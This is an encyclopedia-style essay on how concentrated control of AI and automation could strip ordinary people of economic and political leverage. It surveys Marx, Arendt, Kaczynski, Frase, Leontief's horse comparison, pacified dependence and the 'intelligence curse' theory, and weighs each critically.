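# Economic and political marginalisation of populations under concentrated control of technology

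## Where ordinary people's power has come from

Writers on political economy, and more recently on artificial intelligence (AI), have described several ways that concentrated control of technology could marginalise populations economically and politically. Rulers and owners have always needed large numbers of people to grow food, keep accounts, pay taxes and fill armies, which gave those people some power over them. If a small group came to control machines that did all of this, it would need other people less, and they might lose some of that power. Predictions for everyone else range from mass death to a comfortable life without influence, though some writers doubt that people would lose their standing at all.

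Controllers are the people or organisations that direct the main productive and coercive technology, whether or not they own it. Leverage is what a population can withhold or threaten so that the powerful must take the population into account. The extreme case is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the economically valuable work people do.

In an extreme case, a government could have robots to work its farms and factories, software to assess claims and keep the registers, and drones to control the streets. A general strike would not reduce output. If citizens stopped paying income tax, the government could still fund itself from what the owners of the machines pay. Desertions would barely weaken an army that hardly used soldiers. Citizens would still have the vote, provided the government kept holding elections and obeying the results. Real automation is gradual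 and leaves gaps, so no country is likely to look quite like this, but the example helps separate the kinds of leverage that depend on people being useful from any that do not.

### Five sources of leverage

Labour is the most familiar source of ordinary people's power. In the first volume of *Capital* (1867), Marx described farm workers in Wiltshire whose weekly wage rose from seven shillings to eight between 1849 and 1859 because war, railway building, factories and mines had drawn many workers off the land. He thought the rise trifling, and recorded that farmers avoided paying it by bringing in more machinery, which soon made labourers plentiful again.

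Taxes have given people power in a similar way, because a ruler who lives on his subjects' money has to bargain with them when he wants more. Charles I of England governed without Parliament for eleven years from 1629 and recalled it in 1640 because he could not otherwise pay for a war against the Scots. Its members were mostly landowners, lawyers and merchants. Taxes give leverage to the people who pay them, and the poor have often had little.

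Ordinary people have also had power because rulers need them as soldiers and officials. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp and rebel troops seized Berlin and declared a new government. Senior civil servants refused to carry out Kapp's orders, workers struck, and he gave up within days. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, extends the point beyond the state. It notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to run, and argues that anyone who wants to do something on that scale has to convince a great many people that it is at least acceptable. The Manhattan Project fits this argument poorly, though, because secrecy kept most of its workers from knowing what they were building, so they could not object to it.

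People can revolt even if they have no job and pay no taxes. In Petrograd in early 1917, strikes and bread protests grew into an uprising that ended the Russian monarchy in little more than a week. But the turning point came when soldiers of the garrison, who had been ordered to fire on the crowds, mutinied and joined them.

Finally, votes let people remove a government without striking or fighting. The British voted Winston Churchill's party out in July 1945, two months after victory in Europe, and the Labour government they elected launched the National Health Service three years later.

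These sources of power depend on one another. Income tax comes out of wages, so people who lose their work also lose much of their influence as taxpayers. Revolts tend to succeed when soldiers waver, and an automated force might leave rebels with no soldiers to win over. 80,000 Hours points out that a democratic government is supposed to serve its citizens but also has selfish reasons to do so, because healthier and happier people produce more, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. Automation could remove a government's selfish reasons, though its duty to citizens would remain.

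The vote is harder to classify than the other four sources of power. It is a legal entitlement that formally does not depend on whether the voter works. One reading is that it rests on the other four, as a concession that rulers honour because people could otherwise strike, refuse or revolt. Another is that it is an institution with a force of its own, which officials, courts and parties uphold out of habit, belief and rivalry. Much of the disagreement about advanced AI and democracy is about which reading is closer to the truth.

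### Exploited and unneeded

To exploit people is to take more from them than one gives back, so they must have something worth taking. In Marx's account, the employer buys labour to get some of it unpaid. Workers bargain from a weak position, but the employer wants their labour and loses by their absence.

A person is unneeded if the controllers can get everything that person contributes more cheaply elsewhere. The term describes economics and power, not anyone's worth. Even skilled and willing people can become unneeded, as a good translator does when a machine does the same job for less.

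In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), the political theorist Hannah Arendt contrasted slaves with the stateless people of twentieth-century Europe. She wrote that slavery denied people even the possibility of fighting for freedom, but that slaves still had a place in some human community because others needed and used their labour. She wrote that "nobody wants even to oppress" the stateless.

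Economic marginalisation is a loss of income and of bargaining power in production. Economists often track it through the labour share, the part of national income that goes to people for work rather than to the owners of capital. This share can fall even while wages rise, if total income rises faster. Political marginalisation is separate and means losing any say over the rules. A universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone, could make up for much of the economic loss while doing nothing about the political one, since people who live on the payment may have no means of defending its size.

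Economic importance and political power do not always go together. The historian Yuval Noah Harari (2018), in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, observed that people who were vital to the economy but lacked political power made the Russian, Chinese and Cuban revolutions, whereas many supporters of Brexit and Donald Trump in 2016 still had political power but feared losing their economic worth. There are four possible combinations: people can have both, only economic importance, only political power, or neither.

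| | Has a political say | Has no political say |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for production | Employed citizens of a democracy, who can strike and vote | Migrant workers in the Gulf monarchies, who do much of the work and have no vote |
| Little needed for production | Pensioners, who do little paid work and have a full vote | Stateless people in Europe between the wars, as Arendt described them |

The Gulf case shows that being needed does not guarantee workers power. Construction in Qatar or Dubai would stop without foreign labour, but an employer can usually send one worker home and recruit another, so each worker has little leverage. Leverage depends on how hard people are to replace and whether they can act together. Pensioners, by contrast, have political influence when their labour is no longer needed, but most of them worked and paid taxes first. The worry about AI is that a large part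 of humanity will stop being needed while it still has the vote, and will then lose the vote or find that voting no longer decides anything.

### Surplus people from Marx to Bauman

The idea of a surplus population is much older than AI, and its meaning has shifted. Marx gave it an economic mechanism in chapter 25 of *Capital*. He divided capital into a constant part, which buys machinery and materials, and a variable part, which buys labour. As production mechanises, the constant part grows faster. In his example, a capital of £6,000 is at first split evenly, with £3,000 spent on labour. The capital then triples to £18,000, but only a fifth of it now buys labour, so spending on labour rises by only 20 per cent, to £3,600.

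The demand for workers lags further and further behind the growth of wealth, and part of the population becomes surplus. Marx called this surplus relative because he measured it against the number of workers capital could use to expand.

Marx thought surplus workers were useful to employers as an "industrial reserve army", which could staff a new or suddenly growing trade without taking workers from the others. He quoted the economist Herman Merivale, who argued that if Britain shipped its superfluous workers abroad during a slump, it would be short of labour as soon as trade revived, and that replacing adult workers takes a generation. Competition from the reserve also forced people in work to accept longer hours and lower pay. The reserve included factory hands whom employers laid off and rehired, farm labourers about to leave for the towns, and people in irregular, very badly paid work,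 much of it done at home. Below them were the paupers. They included orphans whom industry would recruit in a boom, as well as the old, the injured and the sick, and Marx called pauperism the "dead weight" of the reserve army.

The unemployed, whom Marx called a reserve army of labour, keep some leverage because employers expect to need them later. Marx noted that when trade unions tried to organise the employed and the unemployed together, employers and economists protested loudly. This leverage lasts only as long as economic expansion requires human labour. If machines could meet each new burst of demand, the unemployed would have no jobs to wait for, and the rest of them would start to fall into pauperism, the category Marx put at the very bottom.

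Arendt wrote about stateless people, whose complete exclusion she attributed to politics. They had lost their homes, with no chance of finding new ones, and then the protection of any government. Some were among the most educated people in their countries, so a lack of ability does not explain their position. A welfare agency might feed them, but only as charity, because no law obliged any nation to do so. In an internment camp in a democracy they might speak freely, but their opinions mattered to nobody. They lacked what Arendt called the "right to have rights", which meant belonging to a community that judges people by their actions and opinions.

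The order of events matters in her account. The Nazis first took away the Jews' legal status, then cut them off in ghettos and camps, and started the gas chambers only after satisfying themselves that no country would claim them.

Arendt's essay *The Concentration Camps* (1948) describes an extreme form of that process. She argued that a camp inmate had no price, because he belonged to no one and the camp could always replace him. The authorities did put prisoners to work during acute labour shortages, but other arrangements would have got the same work done better and more cheaply. Marx's surplus population exists because it serves accumulation, whereas Arendt thought the camps served no economic purpose beyond paying for their own guards. In *Origins* she concluded that totalitarian regimes set out to make people superfluous, since anyone capable of acting spontaneously was an obstacle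 to total control. She warned that the temptation to use such methods might outlive the regimes that invented them wherever large numbers of people seemed economically superfluous and socially rootless.

That warning is a conjecture, and the history behind it only weakly supports the idea that economic uselessness leads to killing. The Nazis singled out Jews for ideological reasons, not because the German economy had no work for them, and then made them superfluous by decree. Arendt's cases better support the narrower point that people whose work has value can still lose everything once no political community will take responsibility for them. Her argument also gives some hope to anyone who expects to be unneeded, because it traces protection to membership in a political community, which a state can in principle maintain for people who produce nothing.

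The sociologist Zygmunt Bauman took up the theme half a century later in *Wasted Lives* (2004), using the term "human waste". Kone Foundation's *Hannah Arendt on the origins and consequences of ideological racism* applies the term to the refugees and asylum seekers who fill prison-like detention centres as states tighten their borders. Unlike a reserve army, which is kept ready for use, waste is stored out of sight or got rid of. Bauman's term also moves the idea from the totalitarian state to the ordinary administration of rich countries, where people can spend years in places where no one has any use for them, without anyone intending to destroy them.

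### Who controls AI infrastructure now

Economic power is still spread fairly widely compared with these scenarios. 80,000 Hours note that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1 per cent. Control of advanced AI is far more concentrated. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build most of the strongest models, followed by Meta, xAI and a few Chinese developers. Most firms that work with AI are customers, and what they can do with it depends on what the developers choose to sell. 80,000 Hours allow that competition could keep making better systems available to everyone, but point out that companies already use some models internally without releasing them.

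## Two outcomes for people no longer needed: elimination and pacified dependence

If a small group controlled machines that could do all the work, the fate of everyone else would depend on what that group did or failed to do. Most writers who take this possibility seriously expect one of two outcomes. One is elimination, in which the controllers kill unneeded people, prevent them from having children, or leave them to die by withdrawing support and access to resources. The last of these is called abandonment, and it requires no organised killing. The other outcome is pacified dependence, in which the controllers feed, house and entertain people who cannot change the terms of the arrangement.

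### Kaczynski's three elites

Theodore Kaczynski, who set out both outcomes in a single paragraph, was a terrorist. He was a former mathematics professor who, from 1978, sent bombs to scientists, businessmen and others whose work enraged him. Smithsonian Magazine counts 16 attacks, which killed three people and injured 23. In 1995 he offered to stop if a leading newspaper printed *Industrial Society and Its Future*, his 35,000-word manifesto against technology, and The Washington Post (1995) printed it that September. The extracts in Agenda Publications' *Unabomber Condensed* include his admission that he killed people to get the text noticed. His brother recognised the writing, and the FBI arrested Kaczynski in April 1996.

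Kaczynski asked his readers to suppose that computer scientists had built machines better than people at everything. People might let the machines make so many decisions that switching them off would amount to suicide. If people stayed in charge instead, a tiny elite would control the large systems, as he thought it already did. Better techniques would give the elite more control over the population. Since nobody's work would be needed any more, the masses would be "superfluous, a useless burden on the system".

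Kaczynski thought the fate of everyone else would depend on the elite's character. A ruthless elite might exterminate them. A humane one might use propaganda, or psychological or biological methods, to lower the birth rate until the rest of humanity died out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" would act as shepherds. They would meet everyone's physical needs, bring up children in healthy psychological conditions, find each adult a wholesome hobby and send the discontented for "treatment". Kaczynski thought people in this world might be happy but would certainly not be free, and compared them to domestic animals.

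Each of these outcomes requires more than human work losing its value. A ruthless elite would need a reason to kill. Kaczynski supplied one by calling the masses a burden, but people can be superfluous without being much of a burden. Villagers who grow their own food are no burden to the owner of a robot factory unless he wants their land or fears them. The elite would also have to stay united during the killing, and any rival group with machines of its own would have to stand aside.

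Eliminating a population by lowering the birth rate would be slow. If women had one child each on average, each generation would be half the size of the one before. At thirty years per generation, it would take thirteen generations, or nearly four centuries, for eight billion people to fall below a million. The policy would have to survive many changes of leadership, and the elite would have to support the remaining population throughout. For anyone alive at the start, this form of elimination would look much like pacified dependence.

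The shepherds need plenty of resources, and their successors must share their goodwill. Kaczynski also assumed that people need to pursue goals that take real effort, a need he called the power process. He argued that without such goals, life would become so purposeless that the shepherds would have to alter people's minds or bodies to keep them content. The evidence for this need is mixed. Long unemployment makes many people miserable, but plenty of pensioners live happily with nothing they have to do. If Kaczynski was wrong about the need, the shepherds would not have to alter people to keep them content, and his objection to the shepherds would need a different basis.

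The inventor Ray Kurzweil quoted the passage in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and named Kaczynski as its author only on the next page. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read it there and was shaken. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired*, Joy (2000) called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured a friend of Joy's, but Joy still saw "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage".

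Joy brought Kaczynski's passage to many more readers, but he added little to its argument about superfluous people and did not ask what an elite would do with them. His main fear was almost the opposite, that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would let individuals and small groups do harm on a scale that only states had managed before. He concluded that the only realistic course was "relinquishment", meaning limits on developing the most dangerous technologies and on pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to give up biological weapons, and he accepted that checking compliance would reduce people's privacy and freedom of action. This remedy fits poorly with Kaczynski's worry about elites, because the people enforcing the ban might end up with technology that nobody else is allowed to have.

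His second source was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who thought people could die out without anyone deciding that they should. In a completely free market, Moravec wrote, robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space, driving prices so high that people could not afford the necessities of life and would disappear. He thought governments could prevent this, perhaps for a long while, by taxing the robots' output. On his account people die unless someone keeps choosing to support them, so even an elite that was not ruthless could cause elimination by ceasing to collect the tax.

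### Frase's four futures

Kaczynski took rule by a tiny elite for granted, but the writer Peter Frase treated it as an open question. In *Four Futures*, an essay he later expanded into a book, Frase (2011) assumed that machines had taken over nearly all work. He asked whether resources would be abundant or scarce, and whether people would be equals or live in a hierarchy. The combinations of answers give four possible societies.

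| | Equality | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| **Abundance** | Communism: everyone can have what they need without working | Rentism: owners charge for access to things that cost almost nothing to make |
| **Scarcity** | Socialism: a democratic plan shares out limited resources | Exterminism: the rich keep the resources and the rest die |

In both rentism and exterminism, a small class owns the machines and has no use for other people's labour. In rentism there is enough for everyone, so the owners can let the rest live well without really giving anything up. Frase told Karlin in *Futures Shaped by Automation and Catastrophe* that this works only if there can be arbitrarily large amounts of stuff. If a decent life for the masses meant a lower standard of living for the elite, he expected the rich to wall themselves off and leave everyone else to slums, prisons and refugee camps. People would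 then die in a campaign of genocide, or through "malign neglect" as wars over resources, climate disasters and untreated epidemics killed them.

P2P Foundation's *Four Futures*, a page of long extracts from Frase's essay, illustrates rentism with the replicator from *Star Trek*, a device that makes any object on request. Such a device could supply everyone for free, so the owners keep their position through intellectual property. When Captain Picard orders a cup of Earl Grey, he owes a fee to whoever owns the pattern for it. People without wages could not pay such fees. Some would find jobs as designers, marketers, lawyers and guards, though Frase expected machines to take over much of that work too. The state could tax profits to fund a guaranteed income, but each firm would prefer that the others pay the tax.

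Unneeded workers would keep very little leverage as customers. Suppose firms pay 100 in tax, and the state gives the 100 to people who spend it on the firms' products. The firms get their money back, but they have given the products away. Any single firm may want those customers, but the owners as a group gain nothing from them. Frase suggested that the owners might still charge people because they need income to pay one another's fees, or because they want to keep their power over others. The New Statesman quotes him on the second reason, saying that for many powerful people, having power over others is "its own reward". A desire for servants and subordinates would give the powerful a reason to keep people alive, but little reason to treat them well.

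Frase's argument depends less on scarcity than his grid suggests. He argued that an elite would turn to killing mostly out of fear that a poor and superfluous population might take its property. The rich could buy people off with welfare, but he thought each concession would invite further demands, and he believed this had happened to employers at the height of the post-war welfare state. The rich could also retreat behind walls and drones, but they would know these defences might fail. Killing the poor would remove the danger permanently. This reasoning doesn't require a shortage of food or energy, and a rich elite has more to lose than a poor one.

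Scarcity also depends on what the powerful want. If an elite used ever more land and electricity for its own projects, both could become scarce for other people even though the planet had enough for everyone. So a very productive economy might still end up in the bottom row of the grid.

Frase described his four futures as deliberately simplified ideal types and said that elements of all four already existed. His evidence that a modern elite would commit mass murder was thin. He cited one American presidential candidate's pride in executions and the president's killing of citizens by drone without trial. Both show indifference to particular lives, which is far from wanting most of humanity dead. Still, he told Karlin that many readers found exterminism the most plausible of the four.

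### Workers and horses

The best-known argument that machines could make people unneeded compares them with horses. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, Wassily Leontief (1983), a Nobel laureate in economics, predicted that people would lose their place as the most important factor in production, just as horses lost theirs in farming until tractors had replaced them all. In a passage that the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints, he argued that a machine can in principle replace any worker who performs a task by following specific instructions.

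The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 21 million in 1900 to about three million in 1960, according to Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee's essay *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015). The decline came late. Canals and railways had not pushed horses out of work, and early tractors were a poor substitute. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, tractor sellers assured farmers in a 1915 booklet that they would always have to keep some horses for light jobs. In 1940, most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor, while only 5 per cent had a tractor and no horses or mules. A forecaster that year could have concluded from a century of steam and engines that horses would keep a large role, but that forecast would have proved wrong within twenty years.

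In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, Leontief (1979) also used horses to show that labour productivity, the common measure of output per worker, can mislead. He applied it to a farm where tractors gradually replace horses. If the farm harvests 1,000 tonnes every year, output per horse is 10 tonnes with 100 horses and 100 tonnes with ten. Productivity per horse has risen tenfold, but the farmer has got rid of 90 horses. Rising output per worker therefore doesn't prove that employers still need workers.

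The comparison is a much weaker guide to what would happen to people. Horses belonged to owners who stopped breeding them, and often sold them for slaughter, once their work was worth less than their feed. The horses could not prevent this, since they could not own property, vote or rebel. People whose wages fall to nothing may still own houses or shares in the firms that make the machines, and they can vote to tax those firms or join others in wrecking them.

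These differences protect people only while they last, and they are already uneven. The *World Inequality Report 2022* estimated that the poorer half of the world's adults owned about 2 per cent of its wealth, so property would give most people little protection. Automation might also weaken the vote and the threat of revolt. The horse comparison holds to the extent that people lose these forms of leverage, but it does not establish that they will.

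Several million horses live in the United States today, most of them kept for riding, sport and company. They are generally better fed than their working ancestors, and they are alive because people like keeping them.

### The case for comfortable dependence

Some writers think people who are no longer needed are more likely to live comfortably without influence than to be killed. Mass killing repels most people, presumably including most of the rich. If machines made food and housing very cheap, supporting these people would take only a small part of a rich economy's output.

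Harari (2017), in *The rise of the useless class*, predicted that many people might become unemployable as well as unemployed. He argued that machines could replace workers without matching all their abilities, because modern jobs use so few of them. A robot hunter-gatherer would have to shape spear points, track a mammoth and know which herbs heal a wound, but a robot taxi driver only has to drive. He thought the new technology would probably make it possible to feed and support people who contributed nothing. Drugs and computer games might keep them content, and they might spend more and more time in virtual worlds livelier than the real one.

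In his 2018 essay on technology and tyranny, Harari wrote that people find irrelevance much harder to fight than exploitation. People without jobs cannot withhold their labour. This helps explain why they might not resist, but it also weakens the case that anyone would look after them. Pacified dependence makes sense for selfish controllers only while the population can still harm them. Once it cannot, people depend on the controllers' goodwill or enjoyment of ruling over others.

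A rumour that elites are planning such a policy has circulated since the 1990s. In *The Global Trap* (1996), the journalists Hans-Peter Martin and Harald Schumann described a 1995 gathering of politicians, executives and academics that Mikhail Gorbachev hosted at the Fairmont Hotel in San Francisco. By their account, participants expected a "20:80 society", in which a fifth of the working-age population could run the world economy. The other four-fifths would live on what Zbigniew Brzezinski, formerly President Carter's national security adviser, supposedly called "tittytainment", a mixture of numbing entertainment and nourishment, with the name alluding more to a mother's milk than to sex. Some participants reportedly suggested modest pay for neighbourhood help and sports clubs so that people could keep their self-respect. This proposal resembles Kaczynski's wholesome hobbies.

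The attribution to Brzezinski seems to rest on the book alone, which gives no transcript. He may well have coined the word, but a conference remark doesn't show that anyone had a plan, and the later online versions that treat it as a secret American strategy add no evidence. The 20:80 society has so far been a poor forecast, since about seven in ten working-age people in rich countries had jobs in the mid-2020s.

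Curtis Yarvin, a programmer who blogged as Mencius Moldbug, described a far harsher version in his 2008 *Patchwork* essays. He imagined a world of small sovereign states, each run for profit by a company. Residents would have no vote and would protect themselves by moving to a better-run state. Yarvin asked what such a company in San Francisco would do with residents who could not earn their keep, whom he called wards. He first proposed turning them into biodiesel for the city's buses, then immediately said he was joking. He described his real aim as "a humane alternative to genocide", one that removed unwanted people without the moral stigma of killing them. The best he could think of was to seal each ward permanently in a cell, with a virtual-reality system that supplied a full and satisfying life in an imaginary world.

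Yarvin rejected the biodiesel idea, so quoting it as his plan misrepresents him. But he did not withdraw the sealed cells, and his mocking tone does not make them a joke. He rejected the biodiesel because, he argued, nobody would want to live in a city whose buses ran on its dead underclass. By that reasoning, the wards' lives would depend on the squeamishness of paying residents, who would have to find out what the company was doing and care enough to leave. The right to leave, which is the main safeguard in *Patchwork*, would not help the wards themselves, because a state that competes for profitable residents has no reason to take in unprofitable ones.

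The novelist and web entrepreneur Marshall Brain depicted pacified dependence in *Manna* (2003), a story that begins with software giving orders to fast-food workers through headsets. As machines replace the workers, the American government moves the unemployed into housing made of Terrafoam, a cheap building material, where the machines' owners rarely have to see them. Residents get a small room and free meals, and robots do the cooking and cleaning. But residents have no money, no work and no way to change their conditions, and security robots turn back anyone who tries to leave.

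Brain contrasts Terrafoam with a community in Australia that has equally capable robots, but where every member owns an equal share of the whole enterprise and can spend an equal allowance. The narrator gets in because his father bought shares for the family years before. Both places support people who do no necessary work, so the difference between them is who owns the machines. The story is useful for separating the loss of work from the loss of power, but it is no evidence that either place would come about, and Brain hardly explains why the Australian owners stay equal.

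### What is wrong with being looked after

Terrafoam is easy to criticise because it is drab and its residents cannot leave. It would be harder to criticise a world where people had large apartments, good doctors, free travel and any entertainment they liked, even though the controllers could still take all of it away at any time.

The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom in *Republicanism* (1997) explains what might be wrong with such a world. Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination. One person dominates another if he has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices that the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the interferer to take account of the other's interests and opinions. A slave with a kind master is therefore unfree even if the master never gives an order, because he could give one at any time. Pettit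 argued that the common view of freedom as the absence of interference misses this case.

Pettit's definition applies even to very generous shepherds. The person in the large apartment has reason to watch what she says about the people who pay for it, to flatter them and to keep her children from offending them. On this view, she has been wronged before anyone threatens her. The objection does not depend on Kaczynski's claim that people need difficult goals, so it still applies if everyone is content with their hobbies.

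Pettit's standard does not rule out living on support. A pensioner who can take the pension office to court and vote against the government does not depend on anyone's goodwill, at least in this respect. A universal basic income could meet the standard if recipients had some power over it that the payers could not override.

One reply is that this exaggerates the importance of powers that nobody uses. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, philosophers who defend the older idea of freedom, argue that freedom depends on how probable interference is. If the kind master is very unlikely to interfere, his slave has lost less freedom than Pettit thinks, and if interference is likely, the older idea can explain what is wrong without appealing to domination. A second reply is that many people have more urgent needs. Hundreds of millions of people today do not have enough food, and many more live at the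 mercy of an employer, a landlord or a moneylender. Most of them might gladly exchange what little influence they have for safety, health and free time, and a philosopher with a secure job is not well placed to tell them they are wrong.

The second reply is fairly strong. Non-domination is one value among several, and someone who escapes hunger by accepting dependence may be making a sensible choice. What people say once they are dependent is less reliable evidence, because controllers who supply their education and entertainment could also shape what they want, as Kaczynski expected his shepherds to do.

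Both replies also assume that the support will keep coming. The poor farmer trades influence for security, but that influence might have been the only thing that could make the security last. Even someone who wants only to be comfortable for life, and doesn't care about freedom in Pettit's sense, has reason to ask what would happen if the shepherds changed their minds.

### How dependence could turn into elimination

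Elimination and pacified dependence both result from people losing their leverage over those who control the technology. Which outcome follows depends on what the controllers want, can afford and fear, all of which can change while the population stays just as powerless.

Suppose that supporting everyone costs the controllers 5 per cent of what their machines produce, and that the unrest after a withdrawal of support would cost them 8 per cent. Even a wholly selfish group would then provide the support. If better surveillance and automated policing cut the expected cost of unrest to 1 per cent, a selfish group would stop, and support would continue only if the controllers valued other people's welfare at 4 per cent of output or more. Cheaper food and housing would lower that threshold, which is the main reason for hope in a very rich economy. New and expensive uses for land or energy would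 raise it.

Support can be withdrawn without an announcement. If a payment grows by 2 per cent a year while the prices of land, energy and food grow by 5 per cent, after 25 years it buys less than half of what it once did. People with votes or the power to strike would normally force a correction well before then, but people with neither would have to hope that someone noticed. If nobody did, they would face Moravec's slow squeeze while the welfare system formally remained in place.

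A change in what the controllers fear could make either outcome more likely. Riots might frighten them into paying more, as riots sometimes have, or persuade them of Frase's view that people they feed remain dangerous, especially if sabotage or home-made weapons let a few dependants do great damage. Joy's worry about what small groups could do with new technology would give an elite a reason to fear even a contented population. People who can do a little harm but cannot bargain may therefore be in more danger than people who can do neither.

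Kaczynski presented his three elites as alternatives, but one could also follow another. A generous founder might leave the machines to heirs who had never met anyone outside their own circle, and the people who had accepted the founder's terms would have no say in what the heirs decided.

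## Governments and firms that no longer depend on people

Kaczynski and Frase both imagined an elite that decides what to do with everyone else. In two theories published in 2025, most people lose their standing without any such decision, as a side effect of companies cutting costs and governments seeking revenue much as they do now. The intelligence curse is a theory about incentives. It predicts that governments and companies would stop gaining anything from investing in people. Gradual disempowerment covers culture and law as well as money, and it predicts that even the people at the top could eventually lose control.

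### How the intelligence curse would work

Drago and Laine (2025) open their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* by asking the reader to imagine running a large company in 2030. A new AI system works 20 per cent faster and 10 per cent better than any junior employee. Using it for one employee's work costs $10,000 a year, at least 80 per cent less than keeping the employee. The boss may like the staff, but a rival that replaces its own junior employees will be able to charge less.

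Drago and Laine describe a process they call pyramid replacement, after the shape of a company's organisation chart, in which AI replaces a firm's staff from the bottom up. They expect most firms to start by hiring fewer graduates, because that saves money without sacking anyone. As AI systems improve, entry-level hiring stops. A recession or a bad quarter then gives managers an excuse for layoffs, and the most junior jobs disappear. Later systems take over the work of middle and then senior managers, until only the top executives remain to direct the software. In the last stage, which Drago and Laine call their most speculative, the boards of a few firms replace the executives as well.

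They accept that regulation, unions, high costs and sceptical managers could slow the process, and that senior jobs built on prestige or personal contact might last longer. But the process would be hard to reverse. A firm that takes on no trainees in 2030 will have nobody with ten years' experience in 2040, so it may have to keep using the software even if it regrets the choice.

Income would shift from workers to the owners of capital and AI, although economists disagree about how far wages would fall. Drago and Laine add that money would also buy more than it does now. Today money alone cannot buy good results, because talented people are rare, hard to recognise and often more attached to their work than to pay, so investors give large sums to founders who have little money. If AI could do a founder's job, an investor could launch hundreds of companies without founders. People who were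 already rich by then would stay ahead, and a gifted person who started with nothing would have little to sell. In the best version of this default future, the world would resemble a richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well but nobody can greatly improve their position.

Governments would face a similar change. In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine argue that powerful organisations look after people because people bring in money and can affect who holds power. Suppose a government spends $100,000 on a child's schooling and collects an extra $150,000 in tax over that child's working life. Even a government that cared only about revenue would fund the schooling. If AI cut the extra tax to $20,000, the government would lose $80,000 on each child. Health care for workers would also stop paying for itself. The government would rely on taxes from AI companies and their corporate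 customers, and it could raise that income faster by building power stations than schools.

Most parents would want a human to teach their children, but Drago and Laine argue that this preference will not keep teachers employed unless someone has a reason to fund the school. This is their answer to the common objection that some jobs will always need people.

Governments would also have less need for people's consent once machines did the work of taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. Voters could still force governments to fund schools that lose money, just as they force them to pay pensions. Drago and Laine therefore think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the intelligence curse, but they also want technology that keeps people economically useful.

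Their own account of history suggests that self-interest only partly explains why states care about people. They give three reasons why states have come to care more over the past few centuries: the moral ideas of the Enlightenment, greater wealth, and the advantages a state gained from having free, educated and prosperous citizens. AI would remove much of the advantage of having such citizens, but it would add to wealth, and they say only that its effect on moral ideas would be complicated. The theory holds only if incentives outweigh wealth and moral ideas in the long run.

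### What oil and minerals did to other states

The intelligence curse is named after the resource curse, the disputed finding that resource wealth tends to make states less democratic or slower to develop. Drago and Laine compare a future government funded by AI to a rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource rather than from taxing its citizens' work.

One of Drago and Laine's main examples is the Democratic Republic of Congo. The country has more than $24 trillion worth of untapped minerals, but about 73.5 per cent of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Drago and Laine argue that rulers who get their income from resources spend only what it takes to extract the resources and get them to the ports, since better schools would not increase that income.

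Congo is a poor illustration of this mechanism. Minerals still in the ground produce no income, and by Drago and Laine's own figures mining supplies only about a third of the state's revenue. In the passage they quote, the World Bank blames conflict, instability and authoritarian rule. Minerals helped finance the fighting, but militias fighting over mines are a different problem from a secure government that does not need its citizens.

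Equatorial Guinea fits the theory better. From 1995 to 2014 it had about as much resource income per head as Oman, slightly above $8,000, and one autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Oman cut child mortality from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010, and most people remained in abject poverty while the president's circle kept the money. The contrast supports the claim that rulers with resource income can neglect their people, but Oman shows that they do not always do so.

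The Intelligence Curse gives several reasons why some countries did better. Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials and working courts before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each citizen. Other states have tried to develop new industries. Saudi Arabia is doing so partly because the age of oil will end, which gives its rulers a reason to educate people and let more women work. AI does not run out, so a government that relied on it for income would have less reason to diversify.

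Oman's rulers spent on welfare because they feared revolt. Drago and Laine do not count this as a real escape, because rulers still have an incentive to neglect people and can return to repression once the danger passes. They also expect AI surveillance and cheap armed drones to make revolts easier to detect and defeat.

They think the intelligence curse would be stronger than the resource curse, since an oil state still needs people to run its ministries and guard its palaces. However, Norway's experience gives some grounds for hope, because it was a democracy long before it had oil income. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, was likewise a democracy long before income from AI arrived, but China, the other main producer, was not.

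### An economy of ten thousand owners

*The benevolence of the butcher*, a 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong, considers who would buy what machines made if most people had no income. In its hypothetical scenario, the buyers are 10,000 people who control all the AGI and robots. They trade goods with one another and leave everyone else to fend for themselves.

The title comes from Adam Smith, who wrote that we owe our dinner to the butcher's self-interest and not to his benevolence. The essay explains why self-interest has worked so well since the industrial revolution. A machine might multiply a worker's output a thousandfold, but it produced nothing without a worker, so owners needed workers, and needed them to be educated and to buy things. AGI would replace those workers. Owners could then grow rich without anyone else doing so, and strikes and revolts would lose their force.

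Drago and Laine describe a similar economy, in which landlords and energy companies prosper while cafés close. Demand would come from the owners, who might want to colonise Mars, enjoy themselves or secure their position. Pursuing these goals could use a great deal of output.

The 10,000 owners would need more than exclusive control of AI to ruin everyone else. People outside the group could still grow food, cut hair and trade with one another using today's technology. They would be in danger if the owners also bought or seized the land, energy and materials other people lived on, or if the older industries had closed by the time people needed them again. Both are plausible in an economy that has automated for decades. In either case, people would suffer because they had lost resources they depended on, which losing their jobs would not automatically cause.

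The essay discusses a plan by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to tax capital and pay the public an income. Its author is sceptical because, if a few people control the machines, shares in a fund would guarantee the public nothing and people would depend on the controllers' goodwill. The author considers several alternatives. AGI could run independently of any owner, or developers could keep it out of robots so that farms and mines still needed people. Humans could also stay useful by supplying the judgements that keep AI in line with human values. The author prefers AI that acts only under human direction, though it is hard to see how anyone would keep it that way.

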